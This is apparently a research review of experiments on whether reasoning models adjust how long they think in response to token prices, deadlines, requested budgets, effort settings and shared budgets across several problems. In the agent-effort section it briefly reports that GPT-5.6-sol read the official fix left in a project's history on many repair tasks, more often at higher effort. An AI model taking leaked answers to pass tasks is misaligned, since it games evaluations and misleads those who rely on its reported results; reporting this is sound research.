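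Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, judged the same 600 samples under each of several deadlines, with thinking on. When the prompt implied a limit of 2.1 seconds, 54.5% of its answers arrived within that time. When the prompt allowed 60 seconds, 51.8% still arrived within 2.1 seconds. The difference is 16 answers out of 600, which could easily be chance, so the shorter deadline sped the model up only slightly, if at all.

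The quality of the decisions also barely changed with the deadline. In a separate experiment on 600 other samples, the researchers measured regret, the expected value lost by not choosing the best action. With thinking on, regret was 0.069 when the prompt allowed 2.1 seconds and 0.070 when it allowed 60. With thinking off, it was about 0.22 at both. If the shorter deadline had removed most of the useful thinking, regret with thinking on should have risen towards 0.22.

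A later check used 240 decisions to compare prompts that stated limits of 2.1 or 10 seconds with the 60-second prompt, for both Haiku and the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Stating the true limit changed the value of the answers that arrived in time by at most 0.02, and every confidence interval included zero. Opus chose the same action 97% of the time.

These comparisons measure arrival times and the value of decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about thinking length. Haiku also had little thinking to cut. In the study's main experiment, where the prompt always allowed 60 seconds, half of its answers used 85 thinking tokens or fewer, and 96% of the answers that arrived within 2.1 seconds used none. A model that badly misjudges its own speed, as GPT-5 did in Garikaparthi's tests, also can't reliably convert 2.1 seconds into a number of tokens. A model that doesn't respond to a deadline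 in seconds may still respond to a price per token.

Negotiation experiments also suggest that models have trouble with limits in seconds. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents had to reach a deal before a deadline. They almost always did when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, stating it once at the start did not reliably make them adapt, and they often did much better if they were told the time remaining at each turn. The study measured deals, not how long the agents thought, but it suggests that a model needs a limit in units it can count, and a price per token is closer to that than a deadline in seconds.

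Time pressure can also lead reasoning models to stop reasoning and give incorrect answers, according to work by Wu and colleagues (2026) that Barazandeh and colleagues cite.

### Paying for actions

Some experiments state prices in the prompt, but for actions rather than for thinking. *CostBench* (2025) gives models tasks that can be completed through different sequences of tool calls, with a cost for each sequence, and checks whether they find the cheapest one. Most of the models completed the tasks well but had more trouble choosing the cheapest sequence. On tasks of length five, only GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro often matched it exactly, and every other model did so less than 60% of the time. A greedy policy, which takes the best-looking next step without planning ahead, matched it 10.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than that policy on every measure of the sequence chosen.

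The 60% figure is less bad than it sounds because an exact match requires every step to be right. A model with an independent 90% chance of choosing each of five steps correctly would match the whole plan only 59% of the time. So a model can fail this test often even when its choices depend strongly on costs.

More importantly, doing well on CostBench takes thought, which the benchmark doesn't charge for. A model that spends 5,000 tokens comparing routes to avoid one expensive tool call would do well, but it might do very badly if it had to pay for those tokens. CostBench shows which models can use stated prices to plan their actions, a skill that a cost-sensitive reasoner would also need, but it can't show whether any of them applies that skill to its own thinking.

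### Whether only the newest models respond

No experiment found so far has varied a stated price across older and newer models, so it is untested whether cost sensitivity appears only in the most recent reasoning-trained models. The idea is plausible because better models follow prompts more closely and do arithmetic more accurately. The two models that stood out on CostBench were also both released in 2025, among the newest available when the benchmark appeared.

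The indirect evidence gives the claim little support. In the urgency experiment, the biggest response came from Qwen-2.5-72B, an instruction-tuned model released in September 2024, before either reasoning-trained model. All six models came out within about eight months of each other, and the two reasoning-trained ones were the newest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of release date. The newest models in any of these experiments are the Claude models that Barazandeh and colleagues tested, and they showed almost no response to a stated deadline. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because they may have been unable to use a limit in seconds.

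Related research also covers few models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compares models' reasoning with human mental effort, but it tested only two models, both from the gpt-oss family. It cautions that its finding can't yet be generalised to other reasoning-trained models such as DeepSeek-R1.

Even a direct comparison of old and new models could mislead. Release date tends to correlate with size, and the models tested at different dates often come from different makers. Newer models may also be better at inferring unstated requests, and so more likely to treat a high price as a request to be brief. The scaling test described earlier would help detect this.

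Default settings can also distort comparisons between models. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), which studies what users actually pay for a reasoning model's work, found that leaving out the effort setting affects models differently, even those from the same provider. Some models think unless the user turns thinking off. An experimenter who left the setting blank could compare an old model that isn't thinking with a new one that is, and wrongly attribute the difference to progress.

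A fair test would use several releases of similar size from one maker, with the thinking setting fixed explicitly. If the same weights can run with thinking on or off, the test would include both settings. The claim would have some support if the newer releases responded to price and the older ones did not, and if a second maker's models showed the same pattern.

### How many runs a price test needs

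A practical problem with that test is that the same model can think for very different lengths on the same question. *The Price of Thinking* cites earlier work in which the cost of a fixed query varied substantially from call to call. That work also found that the model with the lower listed token price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons. With so much variation between calls, one run at each price would be almost no evidence, because the model might think less at the higher price by chance.

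Suppose that a model answers one question ten times and that its longest chain of thought has 9.7 times as many tokens as its shortest. If the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve, a range that wide implies a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 9.7}{3.08} \approx 0.74,$$

where 3.08 is the expected range of ten draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. Roughly two-thirds of the runs would then lie between half and double the typical length. The number of runs needed at each price to detect a change by a factor $r$ is about

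$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}.$$

The constants give the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Working with logarithms also stops one very long chain of thought from dominating the result.

| Fall in thinking length at the higher price | Runs needed at each price |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 |
| 25% | about 100 |
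| 10% | about 770 |
| 5% | about 3,250 |

In the previous section's example, the best length halves when the price triples. Eighteen runs at each price would usually be enough to detect that, even on a question with this much variation. Detecting a 10% fall, which is closer to the effect of urgent wording, would take about 770 runs at each price. This is a good reason to use large price differences.

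The runs can be spread over many questions. If the price shortens thinking by the same proportion on every question, an experimenter could use 770 different questions once at each price, or 154 questions five times each. Using more questions is usually better, since the effect of price may well differ between them. *The Price of Thinking* makes five calls on each of 30 competition mathematics problems, or 150 calls for each setting it compares. If thinking length varied as much on every problem as on the one above, a price experiment of that size could reliably detect only a fall of about 21% or more.

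The same calculation applies to the urgency results, whose table gives no margins of error. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and running each five times gives 990 answers per prompt. If every question were that variable, the standard error of the change in average length would be about 4 percentage points. The distilled DeepSeek model's 0.8% fall would then be indistinguishable from no change, and QwQ's 7.5% fall would be borderline. Most questions are probably less variable, which would make the QwQ result more reliable.

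Averages over many questions still can't show whether a model cuts its thinking on the right questions. That requires a reliable estimate for each question or group of similar questions, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole calculation for every group. With ten levels of difficulty and an expected 25% fall in thinking, the test would take about 1,000 runs per model at each price.

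## Requested token budgets and effort settings

A model given a price for tokens has to work out how many are worth using, whereas a model asked to use 1,000 tokens only has to follow the request. Both tasks require the ability to shorten a chain of thought in response to the prompt, but following a token request is not itself cost sensitivity.

### Asking for a number of tokens

Marjanović and colleagues tested this ability in DeepSeek-R1 with problems from AIME 2024. They asked the model to think for a given number of tokens, from 1,000 to 32,000, give or take 100. The prompt included the instruction "Take the budget very seriously and keep track of it." The model used about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget. Its average use rose by about 20% when the budget doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, and by only another 5% between 2,000 and 32,000. Accuracy was unrelated to the budget, and two other wordings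 of the prompt gave the same pattern.

Even the 20% rise could be due to chance, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. If the researchers ran each problem once per budget, and lengths varied as much as in the previous section's example, the standard error of the change would also be about 20%.

Only one chain of thought in the experiment mentioned the budget, referring to "time constraints" and a limit of 16,000 tokens before the model looked for another approach. Marjanović and colleagues consider the result unsurprising because DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded correctness and format, not compliance with a budget. DeepSeek-R1 also had no running count of its tokens, so it could not easily keep track of them. A small model that Marjanović and colleagues trained to keep to a budget did much better.

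Newer models responded more to token targets in a similar test. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) asked two Qwen3 models to keep their thinking under a target on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Model | Asked for 256 tokens | Asked for 512 | Asked for 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 433 used, 92.0% right | 667 used, 90.0% right | 735 used, 89.3% right |
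| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 397 used, 97.3% right | 479 used, 94.0% right | 565 used, 96.7% right |

Verma concludes that requesting a token budget controlled neither length nor cost, and that each model tended towards a length that depended on the problem. Qwen3-8B exceeded a 256-token target on 82.5% of problems. But it also used 41% fewer tokens with a target of 256 than with a target of 1,024, and the larger model used 30% fewer. Verma counts 735 tokens as a 28% undershoot of 1,024, although a model asked to stay under 1,024 has complied if it stops at 735.

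A model that followed a target exactly would double its thinking whenever the target doubled. Qwen3-8B wrote 54% more when the target rose from 256 to 512 tokens, and 10% more when it rose from 512 to 1,024. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 21% and 18% more for the same two increases. These partial responses were mostly larger than DeepSeek-R1's, but the gap can't be attributed to the models because the Qwen3 models were solving school problems that took a few hundred tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 was solving competition problems that took thousands.

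The shorter answers in Verma's test were about as accurate as the longer ones, so the test can't show whether the models would have complied if shorter answers had been less accurate.

In a separate run, Verma cut Qwen3-8B off after 256 tokens with thinking on. Every response hit the limit, so the recorded thinking averaged exactly 256 tokens, and accuracy was 8.4%. Because the software stopped every response, this average doesn't show that the model kept to the budget.

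*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (November 2026) found that on programming tasks, too, prompts can influence how long models reason, but an explicit token budget doesn't reliably keep them within it. The researchers also forced models to stop thinking and answer after set amounts of reasoning, up to 28,000 tokens. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off, much as in the worked example. Those models could often have stopped earlier with little loss of accuracy.

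### Ceilings sent through software

Users can also send a thinking limit as a setting alongside the prompt. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used this setting to test whether more thinking reduces decision biases such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The models answered questions about 30 managerial decisions under ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Kraishan sent all the requests through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, and recorded the average number of thinking tokens each model used.

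| Model | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's thinking grew substantially with the token ceiling, but the experiment didn't test the other three models fairly. GPT-5.1 accepts an effort level instead of a number of tokens, and the conversion apparently turned all three ceilings into the same level. Nothing enforced the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, which exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% and 52% of calls, and it is unclear whether either model received the number in any form.

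Claude's increase has two possible explanations. Claude may have planned shorter reasoning when the ceiling was lower, or the lowest ceiling may have cut off its longest chains of thought. Suppose that Claude's natural average was 620 tokens and that its lengths varied as much as in the previous section's example. Cutting off everything above 1,024 tokens would then lower the average to about 536 without any change in Claude's behavior, which is nearly half of the fall to 437. The difference between the two higher ceilings can't come from cut-offs, since Claude never came close to either, but it is only 8% and could be chance.

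Kraishan recommends that researchers report the thinking tokens a model used, not just the limit they requested. This matters for effort settings too, because a setting that never reaches the model looks the same in the data as one that reaches it but has no effect.

### Effort settings in gpt-oss

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. The six tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, ordering items from comparisons, and making intuitive judgments about causes. The researchers turned off random sampling to make the answers repeatable.

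The effort setting barely changed the length of the chain of thought. On arithmetic, both models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low. The change was larger on tasks with longer chains of thought, but still small compared with the roughly tenfold differences between tasks. The setting also made almost no difference to how chain-of-thought length compared with human response times, which is the paper's main focus.

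The paper calls effort a ceiling because, on its account, the setting limits how much a model may write, while habits learned in training determine how much it writes for each problem. On this view, raising the ceiling would not change how much the model writes for a simple sum, which would never come near the limit.

The arithmetic results fit the idea that effort sets a ceiling on thinking, but they also fit the simpler idea that the setting had no effect. If low effort imposed a ceiling, the longest chains of thought should have been much shorter at low effort than at high. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports only small changes even on the longer tasks, so any ceilings must have been too high to matter there. The setting may also not have reached the models properly, as happened with GPT-5.1 in Kraishan's study. A one-off mistake of that kind is less likely because earlier work by Vankov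 and colleagues (2026), which the paper cites, found that effort hardly affected gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on five of six tasks. However, the paper and the Vankov study used the same model family and mostly problems that need little thought.

### Effort in agents

The effort setting made a much bigger difference in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, which tested eight newer models at several settings each. The tasks included mathematics and science questions, as well as agent tasks in which the model issued a series of commands to repair software or finish a job in a terminal.

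The paper compares costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so higher effort was not needed for success. On these tasks, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though other increases were smaller. On the terminal tasks, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Each agent task ran only once per setting, but costs rose across so many tasks and models that chance is unlikely to explain the increases.

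Thinking tokens account for only part of these dollar figures. An agent reprocesses its history at every step, so a longer run costs more even if each thought stays the same length. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol made 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. Its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, accounting for 44% of the total increase.

The agents also behaved differently at higher effort. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. The original repair tasks left the official fix in the project's history, and GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high.

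Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost 4.58 times as much. Input charges rose from $0.0021 per task at low effort to $0.0258 with reasoning off, far more than the savings on thinking. In the theory section's invented example of a program repair, some thought at the start likewise saved many actions later. An agent that minimizes its total cost may therefore still do some reasoning.

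*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* had models pick an effort level from the task description. Their choices were not consistently better than random ones in cost and accuracy. The models may have been unable to predict which tasks needed more thought, since they had to choose before starting work.

A simple rule did better by starting each task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check found the answer wrong. For every model on every benchmark, it solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. The median saving was 25.3% on competition mathematics and 41.5% on science questions. The rule requires no prediction, but it does require a reliable way to check answers, which many users don't have.

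### A ceiling, a multiplier or a price

The gpt-oss paper calls effort a ceiling, but the agent paper describes it as more like "a fixed multiplier on computation". Low effort could also act like a higher price on thinking, which would make effort settings more relevant to cost sensitivity.

The two problems from the theory section can be used to tell these apart. At a price of 0.0001 per token, the best length was 761 tokens for the problem on which accuracy rises quickly and 2,197 tokens for the one on which it rises more slowly. Suppose a model writes these lengths at high effort, and low effort cuts the length for the slower problem to a third, or 732 tokens.

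| What low effort acts like | Faster problem | Slower problem |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling of 732 tokens | 732 | 732 |
| A multiplier of one-third | 254 | 732 |
| A price 4.3 times as high | 468 | 732 |

A ceiling, a higher price and a multiplier all give the same length on the slower problem, so that problem can't be used to tell them apart. On the faster problem, the ceiling removes only 4% of the tokens, the higher price 38% and the multiplier 67%.

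In the agent results, higher effort raised costs several-fold even on tasks that low effort already solved. This is evidence against the effort setting acting as a ceiling that only hard problems reach. It doesn't establish that the setting acts as a multiplier, because that would require showing that effort changes costs by the same proportion on easy and hard problems, and the tasks that were always solved are mostly easy.

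If a model has solved a task and more checking can't help, as with 17 × 24 after token 60, the best length is the same at every price. In that case, a model that weighed costs well would have no reason to use more tokens at high effort. But the model has no guarantee that its answer is right, and success at every setting doesn't mean that success was certain. An extra check might raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%, which could be worthwhile if tokens are cheap. It is harder to see how checks could justify a 42-fold increase in tokens.

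Effort settings may work differently across models because developers train them in different ways. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Kimi K3's training penalises runs that exceed a token budget for the problem, which should produce something like a ceiling. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained with a numerical effort value and a cost for each token, which is closer to a price. Even so, Inkling's response to the effort value could be an association learned in training, so it wouldn't show that the model could use an unfamiliar price in a prompt to decide how much to think.

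### How the providers describe their controls

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe effort settings as guidance. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance" that doesn't guarantee a number of tokens. Users of its current models no longer set a separate budget for thinking, and the only firm limit is a cap on total output, which includes both thinking and the visible answer. The software writes the effort value into the prompt, so Claude can see it. Anthropic says that effort affects tool calls and visible text as well as thinking, and that lower effort tends to mean fewer tool calls.

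Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* says that Claude "still sizes its work to the problem" and that the effort setting moves this baseline up or down. The setting seems more like a multiplier or a per-token penalty than a cap, but the description is too general to decide between them.

OpenAI similarly says that its effort setting "guides the model on how much to think" and that, at any setting, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off, so researchers can't use the setting to compare the same model with and without thinking, as they can with Qwen3.

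Google offers thinking levels from minimal to high for its Gemini 3 models, but warns that even "minimal" doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash don't accept "minimal". For the older Gemini 2.5 models, users set a number of thinking tokens, though Google cautions that a model "might overflow or underflow the token budget" depending on the prompt. Google now recommends levels over token budgets for newer models, and Anthropic has also moved away from thinking budgets.

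Anthropic's task budgets include a countdown, which gives the model the running token count that DeepSeek-R1 lacked. But the budget covers more than thinking, so a model could stay within it by thinking less, taking fewer actions or writing a shorter report.

Anthropic also gives users phrases to add to a message. One of them, "Answer directly without deliberating", is meant to discourage thinking, but it doesn't reliably do so in Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, the phrase did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort setting for that message instead.

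This evidence is credible because a company has little reason to advertise that its controls don't work, but Anthropic publishes no figures with the warning. It also tested only whether Fable 5.2 thought at all, so the phrase may still have shortened the model's thinking.

### What this means for newer models

DeepSeek-R1 hardly responded to requested budgets, and effort settings barely changed the length of gpt-oss's chains of thought. In the newer models that worked as agents, effort settings changed costs severalfold. This larger response shows that the settings work, but it doesn't show that the models weigh the cost of thinking. Effort settings don't specify a price or a reward, and developers trained many of these models to write different amounts at different settings. The agents also had much longer tasks, which left more room for their costs to change.

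The failure of Anthropic's phrase, "Answer directly", doesn't show that Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 are insensitive to cost either, because a model could ignore an instruction and still respond to a price.

These two models could be good subjects for a price experiment. If a direct request barely shortens a model's thinking but a high price shortens it a lot, the price's effect is less likely to be obedience to an implied request. An experimenter would first have to measure how much the direct request changes the length of thinking at the effort setting used in the test.

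Effort settings also help to explain why a model might not think less when tokens cost more. Claude Sonnet 5 solved the same terminal tasks at low effort for about a third of what they cost at extra-high effort. If it used just as many tokens at extra-high effort after an experimenter raised the stated token price tenfold, it would be missing savings that it can make at a lower setting, perhaps because it ignores the price or because it follows the effort setting despite the price. Repeating the test at low and medium effort would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that responds to price only at some settings is probably giving the setting priority.

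None of these experiments asked an instruction-tuned model to keep to a token budget. Kraishan included instruction-tuned versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, but ran them only without thinking. The results therefore can't show whether reasoning training makes a model better or worse at adjusting the length of its chain of thought on request.

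## Experiments in which several problems share one budget

When several problems share one token budget, using a token on one problem means giving up whatever it would have contributed to the others, even if the prompt states no penalty for thinking. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a knapsack problem, in which the model has to choose which problems to attempt and how much thinking to give each within the budget.

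### The price hidden in a budget

Suppose a model has 2,958 tokens for three problems worth 1 point each. On problem B, accuracy grows with thinking as in the theory section's worked example. Compared with B, it grows five times as fast on A and a tenth as fast on C.

| How the model spends its tokens | A | B | C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 761 | 2,197 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Equal split | 986 | 986 | 986 | 1.54 |
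| Everything on C | 0 | 0 | 2,958 | 0.23 |

Under the best split, one more token on either A or B would add 0.0001 of a point. The first token on C would add only 0.00009, so C gets nothing. A stated price of 0.0001 of a point per token would lead to the same lengths. In that sense the budget sets a price, which depends on the size of the budget and how many points each problem is worth. Halving the budget raises the price to 0.00034. With the full budget, making C worth 3 points raises it to 0.00024 and moves 1,064 tokens from A and B to C.

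When several problems share one budget, the model isn't given a price and has to work out how much using tokens on one problem will hurt its results on the others. To do this, it needs to predict how much thinking will help on problems it hasn't started, and to know roughly how many tokens it has left. A model could be willing to save tokens and still fail at either of these.

### Exams of 5, 10 and 20 questions

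*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (August 2026) tested seven reasoning-trained models on mathematics exams. Five were smaller open-weight models (two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and three from the Qwen3 family), and the others were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The researchers drew 50 sets of questions for each exam length and reused them with different orders and point values. The prompt gave the points for each question and the total budget, and asked the model to maximise its score. The model wrote one chain of thought for the whole exam, which software cut off if it reached the budget, and then gave its answers in a separate turn. The budget stayed the same as the exams got longer, so thinking longer about one question meant giving up more potential points on the others.

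The table gives rank correlations between the number of tokens a question received and its points, position and difficulty. They run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship. For the first row, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15.

| Tokens correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
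| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |

If a model picked the eight most valuable of 20 questions and used the same number of tokens on each, the correlation between tokens and points would be about 0.85. A good model would also account for how many tokens each question needed, which would lower the correlation, but 0.11 is still very low.

The negative correlation with position is consistent with the models simply not saving tokens for later questions. A model that worked through the list and gave each question whatever it seemed to need would run out of tokens before the end, and the last questions would get none. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the models decided to think less about later questions. In a smaller experiment with code questions, between 96% and 100% of the chains of thought in 20-question exams hit the token limit.

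As the exams got longer, the models attempted a smaller share of the questions. The researchers counted a question as attempted if a model wrote at least 200 tokens about it or brought it up in two separate passages. The five smaller models attempted 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share fell from 64% to 23%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 64% to 29%.

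In ten-question exams with random points, the models also used 32% of their tokens on questions that each had got wrong when given the question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. The questions they chose had a 59% overlap with those offering the most points per token, the same as chance, and a 76% overlap with the earliest questions.

### Whether anything moved the models off the list

Telling the models to plan how they divided their tokens helped them reach more questions. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models attempted 54% of the questions instead of 40%. But the average correlation between the tokens they used on a question and its points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. They had spread their tokens more evenly, which helps only if the extra questions are worth attempting. A hint that they could skip questions had a smaller effect, and a hint to recheck answers did not help.

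The points did affect the order in which some models worked, although the paper's main results show little sign of this. When the hardest questions were listed first and all were worth the same, the correlation between working order and listed order averaged 0.57 for the five smaller models. When the easier questions, still listed last, were worth more, the average fell to 0.23. Qwen3-32B's correlation was −0.25, meaning it tended to start near the end of the list. So these models could use point values to order their work when the points rose steadily down the page, but this result doesn't show whether the points affected how long they thought.

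Because the two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly kept to the list's order in that condition, they scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

Some models may also have shortened their thinking when more questions shared the same budget. When the exam grew from 10 questions to 20, the average number the smaller models attempted rose from 6.1 to 8.1. If they exhausted the budget both times, they used about a quarter fewer tokens per question. But some may have finished the shorter exam with tokens left over, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average rose only from 4.5 to 4.7. On the code questions, the average number attempted fell from 5.4 to about 4.5.

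*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found a clearer reduction in two reasoning models, which used significantly fewer thinking tokens per question as more questions shared a prompt. Their accuracy held steady or rose slightly. However, the paper's prompt template includes the line "Use no more than 100 tokens in thinking." A model following this instruction would also write less per question as the number of questions grew.

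The per-question figures from the exams are estimates, because each model wrote one continuous text. The researchers assigned the text after each label, such as "Q3", to that question until the next label appeared. If a model went back to Q1 during the Q3 section without naming it, those tokens counted towards Q3. Such errors usually pull correlations towards zero, so the true correlation with points could be a little stronger than 0.11. The same errors affected the correlation with position, so they can't explain why position mattered so much more than points.

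To avoid the attribution problem, the researchers also gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the budget. In 5-question exams, the models did 2.6 percentage points better when they divided the budget themselves than with this equal split. In 20-question exams, all seven did worse when they divided it themselves, by 5.0 points on average. Separate prompts also remove any distraction from the other questions, so not all of that loss comes from poor rationing.

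Instruction-tuned models, which the exam study left out, also have trouble with lists that start with hard problems, so getting stuck on an early problem is evidently not limited to reasoning-trained models. Zhao and colleagues had models answer sets of three problems in the listed order and let them skip any. With 512 tokens for all three, GPT-4o-mini averaged 1.19 right answers when the easiest problem came first and 0.32 when the hardest did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 1.24 to 0.29. With 1,024 tokens, both drops were much smaller.

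### Contests scaled to each model

The same token budget constrains a wordy model more than a concise one, so *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) set each model's budget at 20% or 80% of what that model used on similar contests with no budget. Each contest had six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. In half of the experiments the models had no tools and the budget covered output tokens. In the other half they worked as agents, and the budget covered actions such as running a program.

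Thinking counted against the shared budget only in the contests without tools. In the contests with tools, the budget limited actions, but agents could think as much as they liked between actions and so could use thinking to replace some of them. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.8 had a single action for six mathematics problems and still solved 4.46 of them on average.

The researchers compared each model's allocation with the best one they could find afterwards. They ran the model on each problem alone, five times at each of five budgets, and recorded how often it solved the problem. They then checked all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of those budgets or nothing. Among the allocations that fit the shared budget, they kept the one with the most expected right answers. Across 72 comparisons, covering six models, two settings, two shared budgets and three subjects, the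 best allocation beat the model's in 71 and tied in one.

Hindsight gives the reference a large advantage. It uses success rates the model could not have known. It also selects the best of several noisy results and treats them as true success rates. Suppose a model's true chance of solving a problem is 50% at each of two budgets. After five runs at each, the better of the two observed rates will average 62%. A reference built this way would beat most models even if they rationed well.

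The published usage figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper describes the smallest option as 5% of the model's natural use, so a 20% budget should cover at most four problems. Yet the best allocation for Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics without tools averages 4.30 correct answers at that budget. The reference allocation may be based on smaller amounts than the paper describes.

Two other results suggest that hindsight doesn't explain the whole gap. With the 80% budget and no tools, an equal split beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). This is weak evidence, because the equal split got credit for a problem if any of 25 earlier runs had solved it within its share of the budget. Better evidence comes from a rule that made agents try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. The rule used no information from earlier runs and raised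 DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 with the 20% budget. GLM-5.2 and Hy-3 also improved at programming, though the rule sometimes lowered scores in the other subjects.

### Results by model

This table shows how far each model fell short of its best allocation across the three subjects combined. It adds two more DeepSeek-V4 versions that the researchers tested outside the main comparison.

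| Model | Thinking | No tools, 20% | No tools, 80% | Tools, 20% | Tools, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | On | 28% | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 33% | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Reasoner | On | 35% | 28% | 19% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Chat | Off | 38% | 23% | 24% | 16% |
| Hy-3 | On | 41% | 23% | 58% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 46% | 31% | 25% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | On | 51% | 39% | 21% | 19% |
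| GPT-5.5 | Off | 61% | 23% | 38% | 13% |

The researchers turned off thinking for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because they couldn't read the models' chains of thought. The results therefore can't show how either model rations its thinking. GPT-5.5 also naturally used so few tokens that its 20% budget for six abstract reasoning problems was 36 tokens. That is barely enough to write down the answers, so the 61% shortfall is weak evidence about its judgement.

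DeepSeek-V4-Chat and DeepSeek-V4-Reasoner come closest here to a comparison with and without thinking. The thinking version was 2 to 5 percentage points closer to its best allocation in three of the four conditions and 5 points further away in the fourth. I wouldn't read much into differences of that size, and DeepSeek-V4-Chat isn't a clean example of an instruction-tuned model.

### Strong and moderate pressure

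Without tools, models used a larger share of their output on the first problem when the budget was tight. That share ranged from 20.5% to 52.9% across models with the 20% budget, and from 16.9% to 23.5% with the 80% budget, which is not far above an equal share of 16.7%.

Ten annotators read the agents' records and assigned a cause to each problem that the model missed but the best allocation would have funded. With the 20% budget, four of the six models missed these problems most often because they had spent the budget on others. This cause accounted for 42% of GLM-5.2's misses, 59% of Claude's, 66% of GPT-5.5's and 95% of Hy-3's.

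In one programming contest, DeepSeek-V4-Chat had ten actions for six problems and started with Problem C. It used all ten to write a program, repair it, fix compilation errors and run a test. The program was wrong, and the model had not attempted the other five problems, four of which it had solved in separate runs with two actions each. Each repair was a reasonable response to the latest error, but the model never checked whether its remaining actions would be better used on another problem.

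With the 80% budget, four models missed most often because they stopped after partial progress. This accounted for 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses and 55% of GPT-5.5's. These agents gave up on problems they had solved in other runs. So the same models could use too many actions when actions were scarce and too few when they were plentiful, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to do too much.

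A long prompt doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. When the researchers showed two of the models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, their accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

### Plans made before any solving

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested planning separately from solving. Each model was given about 30 problems and had to list the ones it would attempt, in order, with a token allocation for each. In the main test, the budget was half the tokens the same model had used earlier to attempt all of them. The researchers scored the plans against those earlier attempts, so the models didn't solve the problems again. Every problem was worth 1 point, so the test can't show whether models respond to value.

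Each plan received two scores. Advisory scoring counted the tokens each problem had used before and limited only the total. Enforced scoring gave a point for a problem only if the plan had allotted it enough tokens. A score of 0 matches a random order, and 1 matches a planner who knows the token use and outcome of every problem. Across 20 models, ten of them tested both with and without extended thinking, the average was 0.10 under advisory scoring and −0.60 under enforced scoring.

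The second number makes the models look worse than they were, because the random order used for comparison never had to set token allowances and so couldn't lose points for setting them badly. Still, the models gave 80% of their chosen problems too few tokens, typically a quarter of what the problem needed. When the researchers kept the same problems in the same order but divided the budget equally, the enforced score rose from −0.57 to −0.13.

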